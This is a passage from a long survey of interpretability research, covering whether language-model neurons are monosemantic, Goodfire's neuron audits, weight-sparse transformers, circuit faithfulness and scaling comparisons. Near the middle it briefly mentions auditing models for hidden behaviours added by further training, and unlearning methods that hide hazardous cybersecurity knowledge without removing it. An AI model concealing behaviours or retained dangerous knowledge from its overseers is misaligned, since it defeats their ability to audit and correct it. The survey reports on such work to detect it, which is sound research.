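*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that autoencoders take a lot of computation to train. They also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with a good autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's predictions usually became about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to reliably convert the damage into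 an equivalent reduction in training computation, and that nobody really knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

Some of the features these methods find closely match single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features read and write along almost the same directions as a single neuron, and are active when that neuron is. The strongest neuron activations account for most of an MLP layer's computation and are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. The transcoder features that don't match a neuron vary when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random starting point, so some may reflect the transcoder more than the model. But they also represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron does, so neurons can't fully replace transcoder features.

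### Were the classic examples misread?

Nick Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, helped develop methods for studying individual neurons while at OpenAI, and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

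One example is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found another example, a network circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a serious objection because, in the toy model, overlapping storage lowers the loss only if the network can recover the features afterwards. Cammarata also knows of no other published network circuit with the right structure.

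The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed to support superposition too, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems with the network's design, which looked worse because the interpretability tools were weak. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

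Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300 and found all of them broadly understandable. Smaller networks had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, one would instead expect a network short of neurons to combine unrelated things.

The basic toy model could not have shown a network merging related features, because its features are independent of each other and treating two of them as one gains nothing. Two kinds of car, however, look alike and often call for similar responses, so a network that merges them loses little. Whether a small network merges related features or overlaps unrelated ones may therefore depend on how much structure its data contains.

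The experiment also suggests that adding neurons to a network can make each one more specific without making it more entangled. But it concerns a single type of image network, and Cammarata, who judged whether the neurons were legible, favours the hypothesis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, another early image recognition network. It found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to interpret than those based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

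### Counting the jobs of a neuron

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons are slightly more complicated than ReLU neurons. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g (the gate) and u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If g is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when u is 3 and about −5.3 when u is −3. If g is −5, SiLU(g) is only about −0.03, so the activation is close to zero for either value of u. The gate thus largely determines whether the neuron is active, and u determines the sign. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation has the opposite effect from a positive one. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them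 poles.

Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and that about 7% have two related jobs. The researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron in a small one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and modern models. But the three studies used different measures on different models, so it is unclear how much of the change came from a different standard.

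The result depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It sometimes also seemed to have an unrelated job, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score. In smaller samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

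Cammarata attributes much of what still looks polysemantic to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's new jobs grow out of its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had combined the letters and the phrase at random.

This kind of explanation is risky because people can find a connection between almost any two things once they know that a neuron responds to both. Following a neuron through training is a better test, because it shows whether the intermediate steps occurred. Cammarata has done this for some neurons, including the ones that were hardest to understand in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and found that they had spread into neighbouring concepts. A stricter test would be to predict which concept a neuron will spread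 into next.

### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in November, gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's MLP layers consist of many small groups of neurons called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, and a shared expert is always active.

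Tigges and colleagues reasoned that neurons would be a poor unit of analysis if they rarely had identifiable roles, if their strong activations had no short description, or if descriptions could not predict when they are active. They first set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero for each token. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer but increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

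To identify a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output. They repeated this in different contexts and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron usually responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

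AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

In the hardest test, a model used a description of a neuron to estimate its activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron and replaced its activations with these estimates. Where the neuron was strongly active, the estimates reversed 73% of the repairable damage.

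The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because even a rough description can distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of every thousand, and predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. Among a thousand passages, the predictions would pick out the one where the neuron is active, but also about 50 where it isn't.

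Good predictions also do not prove that a neuron has a role. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. (The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) A neuron with random weights may happen to respond to certain words, and a list of those words would predict its activations quite well. The 73% is better evidence because it measures an effect on the model's performance.

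In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) criticizes the figure for weak activations because Tigges and colleagues reported it for only one model and left the shared expert untouched. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Choosing the strongest activations from all the neurons together is more efficient, but still requires 12% to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The group tested 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total.

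Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look unusually selective. If the router sends mostly tokens of one kind to an expert, that expert's neurons will respond to few distinct tokens, whatever their weights. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard grouping algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

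A 2.9% rise in loss may not be negligible either. Bushnaq made the general point that a given change in loss matters more when the loss is already low, because further improvements are harder to get. Weak activations may matter for abilities that affect only a few tokens, and an average over ordinary text could easily hide this.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both when the text should continue with the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it should continue with the name of the fourth Gospel's author. In both cases the neuron raises the score of "John", although it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs.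 An automatic description of the inputs that activate it did not mention that name.

To see what a neuron contributes, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which translates a direction in the residual stream into tokens. It calculates how small changes at an intermediate layer affect what comes later, and averages the results over many positions in many texts. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

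Shone and Dunlap found little evidence of neurons that mix unrelated words, though such neurons were possible. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, with only the list's overall size and sign changing, but that list could combine "John" and "bridge", for example. Every strong activation would then promote both words, and later layers would have to remove the wrong one.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other objections to studying neurons. The first is that if each layer represented concepts in its own way, researchers would have to translate between layers. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts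 related to the fact, so information can be spread out and still be readable.

The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, which has known weaknesses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the positions it averages over add a lot of noise. A version that mostly discards these positions better revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Because the lens outputs tokens, it may also miss jobs that have no obvious word, such as tracking the model's place in a list.

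The 1% and Cammarata's 90% also measure different things. The neuron for "John" has one job if we count what it adds to the output, and at least two if we count the situations where it is active. Someone predicting what the model will write may care mainly about the output, but a complete account has to explain why the neuron is active for both a password cracker and a Gospel.

### Do readable parts make a readable whole?

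The replies to Cammarata mostly concern how much can be concluded from readable neurons. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of the MIT Technology Review article, reports several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

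In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring their progress. This may be one reason clearer neurons seem less important to Nanda than to Cammarata, who hopes to understand whole networks.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. Cammarata estimates how many poles have a recognisable main job. A list of those jobs would fall far short of ARC's standard for understanding a network, as ARC's work on the 432-parameter network showed.

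The permutation networks are a closer test, because researchers had largely correct descriptions of what nearly every neuron responds to. Those descriptions still did not explain how the neurons' outputs combine to give the right answer.

Thompson's evolved circuit shows even more clearly that knowing what each part does isn't enough to understand the whole, since anyone can read each cell's logical function from the configuration. A neuron's description is more informative than a cell's logical function because it refers to something in the text, such as Colorado. But it doesn't explain how thousands of active neurons together produce a particular answer.

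A network can even consist entirely of readable parts and have no short explanation. In the box with twenty switches, the lamp follows a random table when switch 1 is on. One could build this box with a separate detector for each of the 524,288 arrangements of the other switches. Each detector would have one job, such as turning on the lamp for arrangement 374. There would be no entanglement, but the explanation would be as long as the table, because of the amount of information in the system.

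Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The neurons behind subject-verb agreement, for example, were few but had a very large number of connections between them. In such a case, even a small share of neurons with no clear job could matter. If 3% of neurons had no clear job and a behaviour used 200 neurons chosen at random, an average of six would be unexplained, and the chance that all 200 had clear jobs would be about 0.2%. Whether six unexplained neurons matter depends on what they do, but the evolved circuit shows that a single gap can conceal an essential step.

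Neurons may also be entangled with each other, even if there is little entanglement inside each one. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks close to full capacity compress features in something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, because the need for compression is greater in the stream. Using superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, whose method found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

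The toy model fits this view quite well. Its compressed list h has no ReLU, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. If Linsefors is right, then even if researchers find neurons with clear jobs, they would still have to work out which of the overlapping signals in the stream each neuron responds to. They would also have to explain the attention heads, which these neuron audits don't cover.

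A neuron's job may also look simpler than it is because of the texts researchers used to study it. In a reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents the results came from, and suggests checking whether an explanation helps us predict what a model will do better than reading the prompt does. A description such as "active in text about Colorado" could be accurate and still fail this test, because anyone can see that a prompt is about Colorado. The sample may also miss rare modes, which could matter in the unusual situations that safety researchers worry about.

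But readable neurons can be useful without a complete account. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as methods that require training. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

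Shone and Dunlap then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and they learned how partly by studying individual neurons. They had to understand only the neurons that further training had changed in a way that mattered.

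## How the density of connections affects explanation

The connections between neurons can make a behaviour hard to explain even when each neuron has a recognisable function, as with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning almost none of their weights are zero, so every neuron in an MLP layer reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. Density may also be one reason ARC could not explain some neurons in its 432-parameter network.

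Researchers have to change density on purpose to isolate its effect. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers in which most weights are zero.

### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2 and learned from Python code. At each training step, the program makes the usual small adjustment to all the weights, then keeps the largest in absolute value in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if later adjustments make it large enough. Training starts with a dense network, and the share of weights kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The activations are also mildly sparse, because the program keeps only the largest quarter at each point in the network.

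In a sparsely connected model, each neuron can read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Training discourages spreading one concept over many channels because that would use up connections needed elsewhere in the network.

### Circuit size as a measure

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because different code follows a set than a string.

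For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone. They divided the model very finely into nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel. (The value is what a head copies from a position it draws on.) An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The program gives every node an on-off switch and, with the weights fixed, trains the switches to minimise

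task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where c determines how strongly the program favours small circuits. A node that is switched off outputs its average activation over the training text. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by counting the edges in the resulting circuit, averaged over the 20 tasks. A small circuit should be enough for each behaviour if the model keeps its behaviours separate, but if they are entangled, each circuit will have to include much more of the model. Counting edges avoids relying on anyone's opinion of what looks understandable, although Gao and colleagues accept that circuit size is only a proxy for understanding.

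In a comparison of a sparse model and a dense one with about the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Removing only a task's circuit from the sparse model caused its performance on that task to collapse.

Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent. Ten neurons reading from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but only a few in a sparse one. The sixteenfold difference in edges therefore doesn't show that the sparse model uses fewer neurons. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication, counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third only some of them did, and by a smaller margin.

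### A circuit with nine edges

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`, where `("` is a single token. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to this token. One activates for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other's activation is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.

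An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening quotation mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of quotation mark. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative one raises the score of `')`. The head's query at the final position is practically constant, so the key is enough to explain where the head attends.

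The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other edges can matter for different behaviours. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the whole range of training text, some had the same meaning everywhere but others did not. Even here, they have a very detailed explanation of one behaviour but not a complete account of the parts involved.

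Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This suggests that lengthening the list could make the model fail, because extra tokens dilute the average. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, the same as a flat list with one open bracket after 20 tokens.

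Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model wrongly closes long nested lists with a single bracket. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists. These successful predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because they concern how the full model behaves in new situations.

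Both examples are unusually simple. The researchers interpreted only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In their comparison of model sizes, circuits had hundreds or thousands of edges on average. Circuits for more complicated behaviours are harder to explain completely, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). One such circuit tracks a variable's type by copying the variable's name to the place that defines its type, and later using the name to find that place again.

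### More zeros and more parameters

The total number of parameters and the number of nonzero ones have different effects:

| Change | Capability | Average circuit |
|---|---|---|
| More zeros, same total number of parameters | Worse | Smaller |
| More parameters in total, same number of nonzero ones | Better | Smaller |

The first row shows a trade-off between capability (low loss on ordinary code) and interpretability. The second row shows that a larger model can improve both. Gao and colleagues increased the number of channels while keeping the number of layers fixed. A wider model with the same number of connections has fewer per neuron and can arrange them in more ways. Making a model both larger and sparser can therefore shrink its circuits while keeping its capability the same. This is the clearest case of a larger model being easier to explain than a smaller one of equal capability.

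However, a complete description of the larger model may be longer. For a network with one million nonzero weights, specifying which weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million parameters in total, and about 8.1 million bits if there are 100 million. The extra parameters give training more freedom to separate the behaviours, so each local explanation can become shorter while the full description becomes longer. Ordinary models usually grow by adding nonzero weights, and this experiment does not show that such growth makes them easier to explain.

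The benefit of adding zeros also depends on the measure. In another test, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. This tests whether a node can be explained by saying when it is on, without saying how strongly. The results were noisy, but circuits from models with more total parameters generally worked better under this restriction, while adding zeros at a fixed total size generally made them work worse. Training for longer improved capability but generally made the circuits larger.

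Making activations sparse instead of weights leads to a similar trade-off. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models on children's stories. They varied the width of the MLP layers, M, and the number of neurons allowed to be active at once, K. The loss was approximately

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. As a test of whether the neurons were easier to understand, a language model described each neuron, then used the description to judge which passages activated it. The judgments were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 67% for a model with no limit on how many neurons could be active, where guessing would give 50%. Both models had the same number of neurons, so that number cannot explain the difference.

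A system with few connections can still be hard to explain. Each cell in Thompson's evolved circuit had direct links to only four neighbours, but some influences did not follow the wiring. In a weight-sparse network, by contrast, a zero weight rules out any direct influence along that connection.

### Small circuits can be misleading

A pruned circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. Drori showed this with sparse models trained on simple English stories. One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In a nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruning program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task took about 10 nodes, so the larger size was some sign of a problem, but a 30-node circuit would not look suspicious without that comparison.

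Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuits and the full model. In one pruned circuit, a node was negative for female names and almost zero for male names, but in the full model it was positive for male names. A label based only on the pruned circuit would have misdescribed what the node does in the model.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. In such cases, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so the second rule could not be its main method. Many of the pruned circuits used that rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability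 close to zero.

Part of the cause may be a step that rescales the residual stream just before the output. Removing most of the network weakens the stream, so this step magnifies whatever remains. A few nodes that contribute very little in the full model can then determine the answer. When Drori kept the scaling the same as in the full model, the circuits became much larger. The larger of two models then handled names of the same gender better, but the smaller one did worse.

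These results don't directly refute the OpenAI study, because Drori set the removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but for the pronoun task such circuits had around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits fail the strictest tests, which replace an activation with any other that supposedly has the same meaning.

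A harder test of a circuit is to search for the combination of removed parts that most damages the explanation, instead of removing everything outside the circuit at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses such adversarial ablations to divide a small language model's weights into components. The researchers found these ablations important for identifying which components really mattered, and think this casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods.

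### Explaining individual weights

A circuit shows what its weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model was trained to predict. They set the weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then used the most affected passages to write short programs that identify where the weight matters. One such program checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

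To score a program, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program said it mattered, and then did the reverse. Let L be the normal loss, L₀ the loss without the weight, L₁ the loss with the weight present only where the program says it matters, and L₂ the loss with it present only everywhere else. Then:

recovery = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

inverse = (L₀ − L₂) / (L₀ − L)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

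If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in the predicted places lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the program selects at most half of all positions. Without the second condition, a program that predicts the weight matters everywhere would get a perfect score.

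They chose the best program using one sample of text and tested it on others. The strictest test required a reliably high average score over ten new samples. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed:

| Model | Weights | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model | About 99% zeros | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | About 98% zeros | 17.2% | 9.6% |
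| Drori's dense story model | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. If the sparse model has 2% as many nonzero weights as the dense one, then it has 200 for every 10,000 in the dense model. About 150 of those 10,000 pass the test and 9,850 fail, while about 19 of the 200 pass and 181 fail. Sparsity therefore helps mainly by leaving far fewer weights to explain, although most of the remaining weights still fail.

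The exact percentages depend on the method. Using a different language model to write the programs changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. The programs could examine only nearby tokens, so, for instance, they could not describe a weight that matters whenever a passage is about a person. Some of the weights they failed to explain may have a simple explanation of this kind.

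Passing the test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Still, the descriptions can give detail that a neuron's label omits. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, and others for numbers with two or three digits.

### Applying sparsity to existing models

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, because graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and scattered zeros interfere with this. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping models interpretable. A survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists both problems. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that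 better measures of interpretability could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Interpreting much more capable models would probably require a way to use sparsity without training them from scratch.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that researchers can sometimes use a sparse model to find something that a dense model also uses.

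Ignoring a dense model's smaller weights would not work. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the effective weights between parts of a transformer that communicate through the residual stream include helpful and harmful ones at every size. Someone who looked only at the largest could therefore miss important connections and include others that only interfere.

Another option is to reduce the number of links between tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further, penalising each link an attention head uses while keeping the loss close to its original value. These links are activations, and the weights remained dense. In OLMo-7B, only 0.44% of possible links remained active, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across several tasks, circuits in the modified models had between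 5 and 97 times fewer links than in the originals. In a letter-copying task, a version of GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads instead of 61. Much of the density in ordinary attention therefore seems unnecessary for good performance, but normal training does not remove it because it minimises only the loss.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrote the weights of existing models. They approximated each dense matrix W as a product of two sparse ones:

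W ≈ A B

Splitting a matrix into sparse factors creates intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. Exact factorisations with dense matrices needed more edges to reproduce the same behaviour, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and adjusting the nonzero values produced a model with the same loss as a sparse model trained from scratch, but used less than 1% as much text. However, the result had about a third as many nonzero weights as the original, far more than the one in a thousand in OpenAI's sparsest models. The test on the largest model, which had 27 billion parameters, replaced only one matrix. The intermediate units can also vary with the settings and text used to find them, so equally accurate decompositions of the same model may lead to different explanations.

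## What changes when the number of parts grows

OpenAI's weight-sparse models became easier to explain when they gained parameters without gaining connections, but most models gain both as they grow. We have to compare systems that differ in little besides size to see what ordinary growth does. Comparing different kinds of system by their number of parts can be very misleading, as a worm and an old computer chip show.

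### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, or 385 if it is male. Each is a living cell, far more complicated than a unit of a neural network. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* explains that every worm has the same neurons, with largely the same connections, so researchers can combine findings from different animals. They now have an almost complete map of the wiring, but a 2019 review, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, concluded that the wiring cannot predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, still describes the relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

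One reason is that the map leaves out a great deal. According to *Optimal synaptic signaling connectome for locomotory behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers know which neurons connect but not the type of signal they send, such as whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. If each of ten connections could either excite or inhibit, the same map would fit 1,024 different networks. Researchers also haven't measured how most of the neurons respond to their inputs. Most models of the worm therefore treat its neurons as identical, although they behave in many different ways, as *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* points out. This is like knowing which weights in a neural network are nonzero without knowing their values or what function each neuron applies.

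The map does allow some predictions. In one experiment, inhibiting several highly connected neurons disrupted the pattern of correlated activity across the worm's brain. But researchers know little about each neuron, and having only 302 to study has not made up for that.

### A microprocessor with 3,510 transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor whose structure and activity can be observed completely. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical version. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed it through a microscope and identified all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation based on this record gives the voltage on every wire and can run the original games.

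Engineers already have a good explanation of the 6502. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two of its internal stores. The part that does the adding is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would produce anything like this description.

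In one test, Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that mattered for some games but not others. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one that stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording suggest that the test would have worked better if the processor had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they study one behaviour at a time.

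Another method grouped the transistors by their connections and found several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Some groups did correspond to real roles, such as storing a value between clock ticks. Overall, Jonas and Kording found interesting structure in the data but could not recover the hierarchy that electrical engineering students learn.

The 6502 has over 100 times as many transistors as Thompson's tone discriminator has functional cells (though each cell contains many transistors), yet people understand the 6502 much better. Its designers built it from a few kinds of module, so an explanation can treat an adder as a single part. The difficulty of understanding a system therefore depends on how many parts are left after grouping, and someone who starts from the wiring may not find the right groups. Standard analysis methods failed on the 6502, which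 shows that they can miss a simple explanation when one exists. The same could be true of a neural network, but nobody designed its internal structure, so we can't be sure a simple explanation exists.

### Language models of different sizes

*Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer* (2025) argues that language models are hard to interpret more because of their size than because of the complexity of their components. Comparing models of the same kind but different sizes is a more direct way to study the effect of size. In November 2026, inneratom-ai compared 23 openly available models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that they compute every neuron for every token.

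The group repeated Goodfire's test of setting the weakest activations to zero for each token. It measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's figure of 2.9%.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest only 21.5%. The share also fell with size in the other three dense families. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they had to keep went up:

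| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase | Increase per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 18% |

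In the Gemma figures, the share of neurons needed falls while the number rises. If 14,000 neurons are 37.9% of the total, the smallest model has about 37,000 neurons. If 286,000 are 21.5%, the largest has about 1.33 million, or 36 times as many. The largest model needs a share 0.57 times as large, so the number of neurons it needs is about 20 times as large (36 × 0.57).

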